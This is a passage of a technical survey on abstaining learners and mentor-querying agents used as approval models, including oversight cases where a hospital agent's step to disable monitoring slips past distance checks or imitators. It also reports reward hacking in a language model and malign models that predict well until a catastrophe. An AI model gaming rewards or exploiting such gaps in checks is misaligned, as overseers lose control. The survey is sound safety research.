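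For other classes, the learner must still say "I don't know" often, even with such well-behaved inputs. How often depends on the star number, the largest number of inputs for which the class contains one central rule and, for each input, a rival rule that differs from it on that input and none of the others. The director's twenty-property rule and its 1,024 rivals form such a star. For a single cut-off, the star number is 2. If the director approves only transfers between a lower and an upper limit, the star number is infinite, because a narrow enough range can always include one transfer size and exclude the others.

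*The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (Balsubramani, 2015) describes an extreme case in which the inputs lie on two separate arcs in a plane, one all positive and the other all negative, and the hypotheses are all the straight-line boundaries. Many of these lines separate the arcs perfectly. But a line can also cut off a sliver of an arc between two known points, so the lines that fit the data disagree about almost every new input. A learner that requires unanimity among them abstains with probability 1, however much data it has.

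### When the true rule is outside the class

All of these guarantees assume realizability, which a designer cannot confirm from past verdicts. Enlarging the hypothesis class makes the assumption more plausible but increases the number of questions the overseer must answer.

Szita and Szepesvári (2011), in *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning*, relaxed the assumption that the hypothesis class contains the truth, requiring only that it contain an approximation. They proved that an efficient learner of this kind still leads to an efficient reinforcement learning algorithm, but found that learning can be substantially slower than in the standard framework, even for simple problems.

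A small change to the enumeration algorithm shows what this type of guarantee can offer. Suppose the director scores each action from 0 to 100, and the best rule in the class is never wrong by more than a known amount $D$. The learner keeps every rule whose predictions have all been within $D$ of the director's scores so far. If the remaining rules' predictions for a new action span at most $2D$, the learner outputs their midpoint. Otherwise, it abstains.

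The best rule always survives because its prediction is always within $D$ of the truth. The midpoint is within $D$ of that prediction, so the learner's error is at most $2D$. When the predictions span more than $2D$, no answer can be within $D$ of both extremes, so each abstention removes at least one rule and the learner abstains at most $|H|-1$ times, as before. If $D$ is 5 points, every prediction the learner makes is within 10 points of the director's score.

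However, $D$ has to cover every action, including those the designer never imagined. If the director gives disabling the monitoring software a score of 0 and the best available rule gives it 90, $D$ is at least 90, and the guarantee allows an error of 180 points on a 100-point scale. This approach therefore helps when the rules are slightly wrong everywhere, but not when they omit a consideration that occasionally determines the director's score.

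If the inputs come from a fixed distribution, a learner can work with average error instead. Balsubramani reviews a method that keeps every rule whose error on the training data is close to the lowest, and predicts only where all of them agree. With high probability, its error rate on the inputs it answers is no higher than the best rule's error rate on those inputs. How close is close enough depends on the VC dimension $d$, a measure of a class's flexibility. It is the size of the largest set of inputs that the rules can label in every possible way. With $m$ training examples and a permitted failure probability of $\delta$, the method keeps rules whose error rate exceeds the lowest by up to

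$$4\sqrt{\frac{2\left(d\ln(2me/d) + \ln(8/\delta)\right)}{m}}.$$

For $d = 10$, $\delta = 0.01$ and 10,000 examples, the margin is 0.54. The method would have to keep rules that do worse than a coin toss, and would hardly ever predict. A million examples reduce the margin to about 0.07, but few overseers could supply that many verdicts, and an agent's proposals do not come from a fixed distribution in any case.

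### Allowing a few mistakes

Sayedi and colleagues keep the adversary and the realizable setting but permit at most $k$ mistakes in total, with the true answer revealed after every step. For a finite class $H$, their algorithm abstains at most

$$(k+1)\,|H|^{1/(k+1)}$$

times. Take the rules that simply require some subset of twenty properties, of which there are $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$. Enumeration's limit of 1,048,575 abstentions falls steeply once the learner may make a mistake:

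| Mistakes allowed | Abstentions, at most |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,048,575 |
| 1 | 2,048 |
| 3 | 128 |
| 4 | 80 |
| 20 | 0 |

With one mistake allowed, the learner compares the number of rules in the minority with $\sqrt{|H|} = 1{,}024$. If the minority is at least that large, the learner abstains, and the answer eliminates at least 1,024 rules, so this can happen at most 1,024 times. If the minority is smaller, the learner predicts with the majority. If that prediction is wrong, fewer than 1,024 rules survive, and the learner switches to ordinary enumeration, which abstains fewer than 1,024 more times.

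Sayedi and colleagues compare this to a puzzle about finding the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall. A person with one egg has to try the floors one by one, but a person with two can skip floors and risk breaking the first egg. A broken egg corresponds to a mistake. Adjusting the threshold along the way, as in the best solution to the puzzle, lowers the limit for one mistake from 2,048 to about 1,450.

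This count weights all mistakes equally, which is a problem for an approval model. In the hospital example, R∧L∧¬M was the only one of five rules to reject switching off the monitoring. With one mistake allowed, the threshold is $\sqrt{5}$, or about 2.2, so the learner overrides that one rule and approves switching off the monitoring. Sayedi and colleagues' example of a class with exactly one positive input shows the same problem. If exactly one command in a million is forbidden, a learner that approves everything makes only one mistake, but that mistake is running the forbidden command.

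Their algorithm for disjunctions is better suited to oversight, provided "positive" means "reject". The rule is then to reject an action if it has at least one property on an unknown list of forbidden ones. The learner sorts properties into forbidden, harmless and unclassified:

1. If the action has a known forbidden property, reject it.
2. If all its properties are known to be harmless, approve it.
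3. If it has exactly one unclassified property and the rest are harmless, abstain. The answer settles that property.
4. If it has two or more unclassified properties and no known forbidden one, reject it. If that turns out to be wrong, all of its properties are harmless.

Each mistake lets the learner classify at least two properties, and each abstention lets it classify one. So with thirty properties and $M$ mistakes, there are at most $30 - 2M$ abstentions, and $M$ cannot exceed 15. A more elaborate version lowers the maximum number of mistakes to 10 but allows up to $45 - 3M$ abstentions.

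The learner approves only when it knows every property to be harmless, so all its mistakes are needless refusals. If nobody corrects a refusal, the learner stays too cautious but doesn't become dangerous. An approval model could plausibly meet these assumptions in a narrow domain, such as file permissions, where designers can list the relevant properties in advance. The assumptions fail if the list omits a property or if the overseer objects only to a combination of properties, such as reading patient records and sending email in the same task.

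### Ordinary actions with strange ones mixed in

An agent probably does mostly routine work and only occasionally proposes something strange. Goel and colleagues modeled this kind of input stream. An adversary first picks the true rule from the class and a fixed distribution of ordinary inputs. In each round, the input is either a fresh draw from that distribution or any input the adversary chooses to inject. The learner does not know which, and it predicts or abstains before seeing the correct answer.

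The learner's loss includes every mistake and every abstention on an ordinary input. Abstentions on injected inputs don't add to the loss, since otherwise the adversary could increase it by injecting more inputs.

Requiring unanimity is also too strict when the director allows restarts except during a few unknown periods of the day. Any untried time could fall in an undiscovered forbidden period, so a learner that predicts only when certain keeps abstaining. Goel and colleagues propose predicting "allowed" if the nearest known times before and after were both allowed, "forbidden" if both were forbidden, and abstaining otherwise. Each mistake then reveals a separate forbidden period, so the learner makes at most as many mistakes as there are forbidden periods. The expected number of abstentions on ordinary inputs grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds.

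Their general algorithm measures how much the surviving rules still disagree. A class shatters a set of inputs if its rules can label the set in every possible way. Let $\rho_k$ be the probability that the surviving rules shatter $k$ inputs drawn from the ordinary distribution. The algorithm starts with $k$ equal to the VC dimension $d$ and handles each new input as follows:

1. It calculates what $\rho_k$ would become if the answer were "approve", and what it would become if the answer were "reject".
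2. If both values are at least 60% of the present one, it abstains. An ordinary input seldom has this effect, so the input is probably an injected one.
3. Otherwise, it predicts the answer that would leave $\rho_k$ larger. If the prediction is wrong, $\rho_k$ falls by at least 40%.
4. Once $\rho_k$ has fallen to $T^{-k}$, where $T$ is the total number of rounds, it reduces $k$ by one. When $k$ reaches 1, it predicts only if all the surviving rules agree.

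Each mistake shrinks a certain quantity by 40%, and that quantity cannot fall below a floor, so the number of mistakes is limited. The expected totals are at most $d^2 \log T$ mistakes and $6d$ abstentions on ordinary inputs over $T$ rounds, however many inputs the adversary injects. With $d = 10$ and a million rounds, the limits are about 1,400 mistakes and 60 needless abstentions. Any of those mistakes could be the approval of a dangerous action.

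The algorithm also has to know the distribution of ordinary inputs, and no designer knows this for an agent's future proposals. Edelman and Goel (2026) point out in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* that estimating the required quantities directly would take on the order of $T^{d}$ samples, which is a billion for a thousand rounds and $d = 3$.

Two other features fit an approval model poorly. The overseer has to answer a question each time the model abstains, and the theory sets no limit on how often it abstains on strange actions. The model also needs to see the true answer after a wrong prediction, but an overseer who answers only when the model abstains does not provide it.

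### Without knowing which actions are ordinary

Edelman and Goel proved that a learner cannot do as well without knowing the distribution, even for a class of VC dimension 1. For example, 10,000 rounds could be divided into 100 blocks of 100. One block contains ordinary inputs and the adversary injects all the others, but the learner cannot tell the blocks apart. Each block draws its inputs from 100 candidates, exactly one of which is positive, and earlier blocks give no useful clue to which one.

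In any round, an abstention has a 1% chance of being needless, because one block in 100 is ordinary. Predicting "negative" also has about a 1% chance of being wrong until the positive input has appeared. So whichever the learner chooses, it makes on the order of 100 errors over 10,000 rounds. In general, the total over $T$ rounds grows at least as fast as $\sqrt{T}$, compared with $\log T$ when the distribution is known.

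Goel and colleagues had already come close to this rate for classes of VC dimension 1, and for rules that approve an input when each of its measurements lies within a fixed range. Edelman and Goel added straight-line boundaries in a plane, with a combined error of roughly $T^{2/3}$. Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, then covered every class with a finite VC dimension. A designer can choose a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1/3 and obtain, up to constant factors, at most

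$$T^{3\alpha} \text{ mistakes} \qquad\text{and}\qquad d^2 (\log T)^{5/3}\, T^{1-\alpha} \text{ needless abstentions.}$$

A smaller $\alpha$ gives fewer mistakes and more abstentions. Some trade-off of this type is provably unavoidable. In a million rounds, for example, an adversary can force any learner to make, on average, either about 31 mistakes or 500 needless abstentions.

Their algorithm, AbstainBoost, handles the unknown distribution by creating a separate learner for every possible guess about which past rounds were ordinary, up to a certain number of rounds. One of these guesses is right, and a voting procedure ensures that the final predictions are not much worse than that learner's. There are far too many guesses for the algorithm to be practical, but it shows that learning is possible in principle. The bounds are also weak at realistic scales. With a million rounds, $d = 1$, $\alpha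 = 1/4$ and the constant factor set to one, the limit on needless abstentions is about 2.5 million, more than the number of rounds.

The result for all classes also requires an oblivious adversary, one that fixes the injected inputs in advance. An AI agent that rewords a refused proposal and tries again is adaptive, because its proposals depend on earlier verdicts. Yu and Blanchard extend the guarantee to adaptive adversaries for classes with extra structure, including linear classifiers in any number of dimensions. It is still unknown whether the guarantee holds against adaptive adversaries for every class of finite VC dimension.

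The same paper also analyses a version in which the learner sees the correct answer only when it has made a prediction, and obtains nearly the same guarantees. This is the reverse of KWIK feedback. It would suit an agent that refuses by default when the model abstains, with the overseer auditing everything the model decides, but the audit would take up most of the time that the model was meant to save.

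All three papers assume that some rule in the class fits every answer. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* extends the injection model to noisy answers, which real overseers will inevitably give.

### Neural networks

No published KWIK guarantee appears to cover the kind of neural networks used as approval models. jessicat noted in *Reliable prediction* (2016) that KWIK results were hard to obtain for anything more complicated than a small finite set of experts or a class of linear predictors. More recent work on abstention with neural networks offers different guarantees.

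Enumeration formally applies to neural networks. A network with a billion 16-bit weights has $2^{16\text{ billion}}$ possible settings, and the limit on abstentions is one less than that. This limit is too large to be useful. The procedure is also useless, because networks flexible enough to fit the training data in many ways will disagree about almost any new action.

A designer could instead freeze a trained network and treat approval as a linear function of its internal representation. The linear KWIK algorithms would apply only if approval were linear in that representation, and they could abstain very often when the answers are noisy. With $n = 1{,}000$ numbers per input and a permitted error of $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the limit of roughly $n^3/\varepsilon^4$ comes to $10^{13}$ abstentions, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. Balsubramani reports a limit of roughly $n/\varepsilon^2$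 against an oblivious adversary, which would be about 100,000 abstentions.

*Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) proves a result for neural networks directly. Its algorithm, NeuralCAL++, chooses which examples to have labelled and may abstain. The number of labels it needs grows only with a power of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted excess error, so reducing that error a thousandfold requires relatively few extra labels. But this is an active-learning guarantee about average performance on a fixed distribution, so it does not rule out a confident mistake on a novel action.

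*Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) drops the fixed distribution and lets an adversary choose the inputs to a language model. In each round, the learner picks one procedure from a finite set, and that procedure either gives an answer or outputs "I don't know". The learner then finds out whether the result was acceptable, but not what the correct answer was. The aim is to keep the share of given answers that are wrong below a chosen level. At a level of 5%, an approval model could still get one in twenty of its verdicts wrong, and the overseer would have to check the model's verdicts to supply the feedback.

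A finite set of networks can have a KWIK guarantee if the designer treats each trained network as a single hypothesis. jessicat describes a version with 100 experts, where the learner predicts only if all the experts that have done well so far roughly agree, and otherwise asks a person. With noise-free yes-or-no verdicts, enumeration over 100 networks abstains at most 99 times and never makes a mistake, as long as at least one of the networks is right about every action the agent will ever propose.

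## Asking a mentor when a single mistake may be irreversible

Limiting the number of mistakes helps little if a single one could wipe the hospital's patient records. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) and *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) each present an agent designed for this situation. Both agents can query a person at any step, and the person answers by choosing the action. This person, called a mentor in the first paper and a demonstrator in the second, has the overseer's role. Either design can serve as an approval model if the input describes a proposed step and the only two actions are to carry it out or drop it. Both guarantees measure the agent against the overseer, so they are of little use if the overseer cannot judge the step.

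### The product of payoffs

In the first design, the payoff $\mu_t(x,y)$ is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at step $t$ if the agent takes action $y$ on input $x$, given that no catastrophe has happened before. A catastrophe is any irreparable harm. The agent's chance of getting through all $T$ steps is the product of its payoffs:

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,y_t).$$

A payoff of 0.999 at every step gives a high average, but the chance of having avoided catastrophe falls to about 37% after 1,000 steps and about 0.005% after 10,000.

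The agent's regret is the overseer's product minus the agent's. Plaut and colleagues want both the regret and the share of steps with a query to approach zero as $T$ grows. Standard guarantees for learners of this kind require only that the average loss per step approach zero, which permits any number of disasters as long as they become rare. Here the total risk must approach zero, so an agent with a longer run ahead of it must be more careful at each step.

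The agent never observes its payoffs, because nobody can see the probability of a disaster that didn't happen. It learns only from the overseer's answers, and it needs some reason to think that an answer about one input applies to another. Plaut and colleagues assume what they call local generalization. Inputs are points in an $n$-dimensional space, $\pi^m(x)$ is the action the overseer would choose on input $x$, and for some constant $L$ and all inputs $x$ and $x'$,

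$$\big|\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x,\pi^m(x'))\big| \le L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert.$$

Both payoffs are for acting on the present input $x$. The first comes from the overseer's choice on $x$, and the second from the choice the overseer made on an earlier input $x'$. If $L=2$ and the inputs are 0.01 apart, reusing the earlier choice changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most two percentage points.

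### Why occasional queries can fail

Even under this assumption, an agent that rarely asks its mentor can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the fraction of steps on which an algorithm queries the mentor approaches zero, its worst-case expected regret approaches 1. This holds even when the inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1 and the algorithm is given $L$ and all the inputs in advance.

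The proof divides the range from 0 to 1 into equal sections, and in each section one of two actions is right. The right action is perfectly safe. The wrong one is also safe at the section's edges, but its payoff falls towards the middle as steeply as $L$ allows. Because both payoffs are 1 at every edge, an answer in one section gives no information about any other.

With a million steps, 10,000 sections, 1,000 queries and $L=1$, the agent makes no queries in at least 9,000 sections. It can only guess there, so it takes about 450,000 wrong actions. At an average risk of 1 in 40,000 per wrong action, its chance of avoiding catastrophe falls to about 1 in 77,000, although the overseer would certainly have avoided it.

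The number of sections has to be well above the number of queries but well below the number of steps. With a million sections, each wrong action would be so close to harmless that even an agent that always chose wrongly would have about a 78% chance of avoiding catastrophe.

### Acting only near past answers

The construction needs an overseer whose choices can switch arbitrarily from section to section. Plaut and colleagues get a positive result by assuming that the overseer's rule belongs to a known class of limited flexibility. Besides local generalization, they require one of two conditions:

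- The class has a finite VC dimension $d$, and no set of inputs is ever more than $1/\sigma$ times as likely as it would be under a uniform distribution.
- The class has a finite Littlestone dimension $d$, which is the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best possible learner. The inputs can then be arbitrary.

A single cut-off on a continuous scale, such as the director's limit on the size of a transfer, meets only the first condition. The class of such cut-offs has a VC dimension of 1 but an infinite Littlestone dimension.

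The algorithm gives a weight to each rule in a finite set that approximates the class, and then works as follows:

1. On randomly chosen steps, it queries the overseer and lowers the weight of every rule that disagrees with the answer.
2. On the other steps, it picks a rule at random, favouring those with high weights, and that rule proposes an action.
3. It measures the distance from the present input to the nearest stored input on which the overseer chose the same action.
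4. If the distance is above a threshold, it queries the overseer, takes the overseer's action and stores the answer. Otherwise, it takes the proposed action.

The weights limit how many wrong actions the agent takes, and the threshold limits how much risk each one can add. With a million steps and one-dimensional inputs, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the threshold is 0.0001 and the agent takes about 100 wrong actions. If $L=1$, these actions together add a risk of about 1%. Copying the nearest answer without the weights would be much worse, because the agent might be slightly wrong on every step.

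Step 3 suits an approval model because the model can take an action by itself only if the overseer has approved something close to it. In the linear KWIK example, by contrast, the learner could predict the cost of a stretch of path far from anything it had observed.

In general, the regret is at most of the order of

$$\frac{dL}{\sigma}\,T^{-1/(2n+1)}\log T,$$

and the number of queries grows roughly as $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$. The guarantee still allows mistakes, and it depends on mistakes near past answers being mild. If every departure from the overseer's choice were fatal, the agent could not afford a single one. Plaut and colleagues prove that this is too much to ask, even with a finite VC dimension and well-spread inputs.

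### When actions change what comes next

This model compares the agent and the overseer on the same sequence of inputs, and the agent's only aim is to avoid catastrophe. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) extends it to agents whose actions determine the situations they face later, with no resets. In this setting, the agent should earn nearly as much reward as the overseer would have from the same starting point.

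A problem called "Heaven or Hell" illustrates the difficulty. One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and an agent that has tried neither cannot tell which is which. An agent that went to Hell would count as successful under some earlier definitions, because all actions there are equally good, so it does as well as possible from then on. The new definition instead compares the agent with an overseer who went to Heaven.

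The proof starts with a learner that receives the right answer at every step, converts it into one that receives answers only on randomly chosen steps, and then adds the distance check. Without further changes, the resulting agent earns nearly as much reward as the overseer. It may fall short by reaching worse situations than the overseer would, and by choosing worse actions in the situations it reaches. Local generalization limits the first kind of shortfall when it holds for the probabilities of the next situation, and the second when it also holds for the rewards. Under both assumptions, the total shortfall is at most $T+1$ times the bound on irreversible damage. Since that bound approaches zero as $T$ grows, the average shortfall per step does too.

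The number of queries depends heavily on the dimension of the inputs. For a million steps, again without constants and logarithmic factors, the two algorithms' bounds correspond to these shares of steps with a query:

| Dimensions | 2024 algorithm | 2025 algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 3% |
| 10 | 72% | 53% |
| 100 | 97% | 93% |

With ten dimensions, the share falls to 10% only after $10^{42}$ steps for the first algorithm and $10^{22}$ for the second. The 2025 paper acknowledges this weakness and suggests starting from recorded decisions, so that the agent doesn't have to cover the whole space with queries.

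### When distance does not track safety

The agent doesn't need to know $L$, but it must measure distances in a space where local generalization holds. Plaut and colleagues compare this to having a perfect OOD detector. In their example, the risk of cancer jumps for any spot on an X-ray over 3 mm, so a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot are close in size but very different in risk. They are right that a better encoding would place the two spots far apart, but whoever builds that encoding must already know about the jump.

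The distance check can fail when the encoding is wrong, as with the hospital's monitoring software. If the only features are whether a step is reversible and whether it is logged, switching off the monitoring during an update is encoded as (1,1), at distance zero from hundreds of approved steps. Suppose that dropping the step is perfectly safe and that carrying it out leaves a 60% chance of avoiding catastrophe. Local generalization would then require the difference of 0.4 to be no greater than $L \times 0$, which is false for every $L$. The step still passes the distance check, so the agent switches the monitoring off.

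Adding M (disables monitoring) as a third feature puts the step at distance 1 from its nearest approved neighbour, so any threshold below 1 triggers a query. But if M contributes only 0.01 to the distance, an agent with a threshold of 0.05 treats the step as familiar, even though local generalization still holds with $L=40$. The same problem can arise with distances in a neural network's learned features.

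*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes a real case in the video game CoinRun. An agent trained on levels where the coin was always at the far right, then played 1,000 levels where the coin could be anywhere. It tended to run past the coin to the right-hand wall. A second agent, trained on the new kind of level, acted as the overseer and took over whenever the first agent asked for help.

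Asking for help always improved the results, but the timing was poor. When the agent asked because it was unsure which action to take, it usually asked at the wall, after missing the coin. Using the agent's internal features to detect unusual inputs worked better, but only about as well as asking at random.

To find out why, Trinh and colleagues trained two more policies for asking, this time on the new levels. The policy given the screen asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The policy given only the agent's internal features asked 6.1% of the time with the coin present and 13.4% without it, mostly near ledges. The internal features apparently did not represent the coin, because the agent had been able to win in training just by running right. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) turned the problem into a benchmark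 with more varied environments, where the agent has no contact with the expert during training.

The coin plays the same role here as M in the hospital. A large language model's features probably represent monitoring software, but M must also have enough weight in the distance.

### An imitator that underestimates

Cohen and colleagues use probabilities instead of distances. Their imitator starts with a finite or countable set of models of the overseer. Each model gives the probability of every action in every situation and has a prior weight. After each answer from the overseer, the imitator updates the weights by Bayes' rule. It multiplies each model's weight by the probability that model assigned to the overseer's choice, then rescales the weights to sum to 1.

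At each step, the imitator ranks the models by weight. A model belongs to the top set if its weight is at least $\alpha$ times the combined weight of that model and all those above it. For each action $a$, the imitator uses the lowest probability that any model in the top set gives it, and it queries with the probability left over:

$$p(a) = \min_{\pi\,\in\,\text{top set}} \pi(a), \qquad q = 1-\sum_a p(a).$$

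Suppose the hospital agent proposes to copy files by a reversible but unlogged route. Two models of the director have equal weights, and $\alpha = 0.01$:

| | Carry out | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| Model A (reversibility is enough) | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Model B (the step must also be logged) | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Lower of the two | 0.10 | 0.05 |

The imitator carries out the step with probability 0.10, drops it with probability 0.05 and queries the director with probability 0.85. An imitator that averaged the models would carry it out with probability 0.525 and never ask.

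If the imitator asks and the director drops the step, model A's weight falls from 0.5 to about 0.053. A second refusal of the same kind reduces it to about 0.003. Model A then leaves the top set, and the imitator follows model B without asking.

Cohen and colleagues tested the design on a simulated travel agent who recommends restaurants to three demanding clients. There were about half a million possible models of the travel agent, one of them correct. A client would leave if the pattern of recommendations clearly differed from that client's tastes. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, the imitator averaged 487 queries per run and no client left. About three-eighths of the steps involved a client, so the imitator asked for help with roughly 4% of the recommendations.

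### How unlikely events stay unlikely

Let $w$ be the prior weight of the true model. With probability at least $1-\alpha/w$, the true model stays in the top set at every step. While it does, the imitator never chooses an action by itself with a higher probability than the overseer would. The overseer can also choose that action when queried, so the action's total probability is at most $1+q$ times the overseer's. In the example, if model B is true, the files get copied with probability $0.10 + 0.85 \times 0.10 = 0.185$, which is 1.85 times the director's own rate.

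These factors multiply over time. After ten steps with $q=0.85$ and no further queries, an event with a one-in-a-million chance under the overseer has a chance of at most about 470 in a million. An event that is impossible under the overseer stays impossible.

The general theorem is weaker because the limit on queries holds only on average, and a rare disaster might coincide with an unusually long period of asking. Let $P_d$ be the probability of a bad event within $t$ steps if the overseer makes every choice. Let $P_i$ be the probability that it happens under the imitator while the true model stays in the top set. If neither the environment nor the overseer reacts to who chose an action, then

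$$P_d \ge P_i\,\exp\!\left(-\,t^{2/3}\,s^{1/3}\,P_i^{-1/3}\right), \qquad s = \frac{|A|}{\alpha^3}\left(\frac{24}{w}+12\right),$$

where $|A|$ is the number of actions. The quantity $s$ is also a limit on the expected sum of the cubes of all the query probabilities, so these probabilities must approach zero.

The inequality restricts $P_i$ only if $P_d$ is below $\exp(-t^{2/3}s^{1/3})$. With two actions, $\alpha=0.01$ and $w=0.5$, $s$ is 120 million. Over 1,000 steps, the overseer's probability would have to be below about $10^{-21{,}000}$ for the theorem to give any protection. In practice, the theorem offers little assurance beyond things the overseer would never do, even for those the overseer would do very rarely.

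*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows why using the lowest probability matters in new situations. In a rich enough set, every model has variants that behave identically until some unprecedented event and then start maximising reward. Past data cannot distinguish these variants from the original, so an imitator that averages its models gives some probability to switching to reward maximisation. A reward-seeking agent that has to stay close to the imitator can exploit this.

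They observed a related effect in a language model that played a teacher and earned reward when a simulated student sounded positive. Although they limited how far it could depart from the original model, it learned to send empty replies, because a silent student scored as neutral. An imitator that uses the lowest probability from its top set of models would rule out such behaviour if that set included the true model and the true model gave the behaviour no chance. Computing the top set is intractable for large models. An ensemble might approximate it, but they are reluctant to recommend this where catastrophes are possible, unless there is a strong argument that the ensemble covers all the important possibilities.

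### When the true overseer is missing from the prior

The second design avoids the problem with distance, but it assumes that the true model of the overseer has some prior weight. Suppose the imitator has four models of the hospital director, one for each of the rules R, L, R∧L and R∨L. Each model follows its rule 99% of the time. Because the step is reversible and logged, all four give a 99% chance that the director would switch off the monitoring. The lowest probabilities that any model gives are then 0.99 for carrying out the step and 0.01 for dropping it. These sum to 1, so the imitator never asks, and it switches off the monitoring 99% of the time.

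Cohen and colleagues suggest that a close approximation to the true model may be enough, provided it also gives the bad event a low probability. R∧L matches the director on every step that leaves the monitoring alone, but it gives the disastrous step a probability of 0.99.

We now add a fifth model for the true rule, R∧L∧¬M, with a prior weight of 0.001. If $\alpha = 0.01$, this weight is too small for the model to enter the top set, and the imitator switches off the monitoring as before. If $\alpha = 0.00001$, the model is included, the lowest probability for each action is 0.01, and the imitator asks with probability 0.98. Cohen and colleagues advise setting $\alpha$ a few orders of magnitude below the true model's weight, but admit that they cannot offer general guidance on estimating that weight.

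A very small $\alpha$ is safer but can require many more queries. michaelcohen (2021) presented the design in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* on the AI Alignment Forum, where Paul Christiano replied with a hard case. There are $N$ models, one of them correct, and $N$ decisions. On one unknown decision, all the wrong models recommend the same catastrophic action. On each of the others, a single wrong model disagrees with the rest. A safe imitator has to ask about every decision, so the number of queries is inversely proportional to the correct model's prior weight, which could be extremely small. michaelcohen agreed, but thought the case unrealistic, at least early on, when most of the wrong models would make obvious errors and each answer would eliminate many of them.

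In the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy proposed a rule that requires fewer queries, for overseers who always answer consistently. The rule assumes that malign models, which predict well until a false prediction would be disastrous, have a combined prior weight of at most $\epsilon$, and that the true model has a weight of at least $\delta$. The imitator acts if the surviving models agree or if the weight behind one action exceeds the weight behind the other by more than $\epsilon$. Otherwise, it queries the overseer. The number of queries is on the order of $\log(1/\epsilon) + \epsilon/\delta$. With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.001$, that is about 17, compared with about 1,000 in Christiano's case. Christiano accepted the argument but thought $\epsilon/\delta$ might be $2^{100}$ or more.

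Kosoy's rule would also switch off the hospital's monitoring. The four rules that approve the step have a combined weight of 0.999, which exceeds the 0.001 weight of the rule that rejects it by far more than $\epsilon$. Kosoy explicitly assumes that predictions are safe once the malign models are gone, but these four rules leave out the monitoring without being malign.

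## Confidence scores and confident errors far from the training data

KWIK learners and mentor-based agents decide when to ask by tracking the surviving hypotheses or the distance to past answers. An ordinary neural network tracks neither. The simplest way to make one abstain is to read its confidence from its output and query the overseer when confidence is low. This often works on inputs that resemble the training data, but it can fail completely far from that data, because confidence can keep rising as an input becomes less familiar.

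### Four scores from one set of outputs

A classifier's last layer produces one number for each possible answer, called a logit. An approval model with two verdicts has a logit for "approve" and another for "reject". The softmax function turns the logits $f_1, \dots, f_K$ into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{f_k}}{\sum_{j} e^{f_j}}.$$

Four common scores use these numbers. The table shows each score for two actions, one with logits of 4 for "approve" and 0 for "reject", and the other with logits of 10 and 6.

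| Score | Formula | Sign of novelty | Logits (4, 0) | Logits (10, 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | $\max_k p_k$ | low | 0.982 | 0.982 |
| Entropy | $-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$ | high | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| Maximum logit | $\max_k f_k$ | low | 4 | 10 |
| Energy | $-\ln \sum_k e^{f_k}$ | high | −4.02 | −10.02 |

Softmax probability and entropy depend only on the gaps between logits, so they cannot separate the two actions. With only two verdicts, entropy always ranks actions in the same order as the maximum softmax probability, so it adds no information. The maximum logit and the energy also depend on the logits' overall level, and the second action looks more familiar by both measures.

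*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) established the maximum softmax probability as the standard detector. Its values are misleading as probabilities. A network trained on handwritten digits classified random noise with an average confidence of 91%. The score was still useful for ranking, with an AUROC of 0.90, because the network was usually even more confident about real digits. A designer therefore has to set the threshold from scores on familiar inputs instead of just requiring 90% confidence.

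In the same experiments, how well confidence distinguished novel inputs from familiar ones depended heavily on the kind of novelty. A classifier trained to judge film reviews was noticeably less confident about reviews of other products, and the AUROC was 0.95. A network trained to label parts of speech in newspaper text was 93% confident on average about words from blogs, and the AUROC was only 0.61.

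The maximum logit helps when a classifier has many similar classes. A network may divide its probability for a familiar dog among several breeds, which makes the photograph look novel. Logits avoid this problem because they do not have to sum to 1. In *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019) found that using the maximum logit instead of the maximum probability raised the average AUROC from 0.76 to 0.86 for a network with 365 types of scene. It made almost no difference with ten classes, so it has little to offer an approval model with two verdicts.

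The energy score combines all the logits. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) compares a familiar photograph with a picture of a house number that was novel to the network. The softmax confidences were nearly equal, at 1.0 and 0.99, but the energies were −11.19 and −7.11. Across six collections of novel images, the average FPR@95 was 33% with energy and 51% with softmax confidence, although energy had the lower AUROC on two of them.

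Liu and colleagues argue that ordinary training lowers the energy of training inputs. Training tends to do this but is not guaranteed to, because the training loss does not fix the energy level that the energy score relies on. Adding the same amount to every logit shifts the energy by that amount but leaves the loss unchanged.

### Why confidence can grow with distance

Many networks are built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that the softmax confidence of such a network approaches 100% along almost any straight line leading away from the origin. The argument has four steps:

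1. Fix which units are on and which are off. Every layer then only multiplies, adds and shifts, so each logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant.
2. A network has finitely many on/off patterns. Each pattern applies in one region of the input space, and the regions are convex, meaning that a straight line that leaves one never returns to it.
3. Take an input $x$ and scale it up to $\alpha x$. As $\alpha$ grows, the scaled input can cross only finitely many regions, so it eventually enters one that it never leaves.
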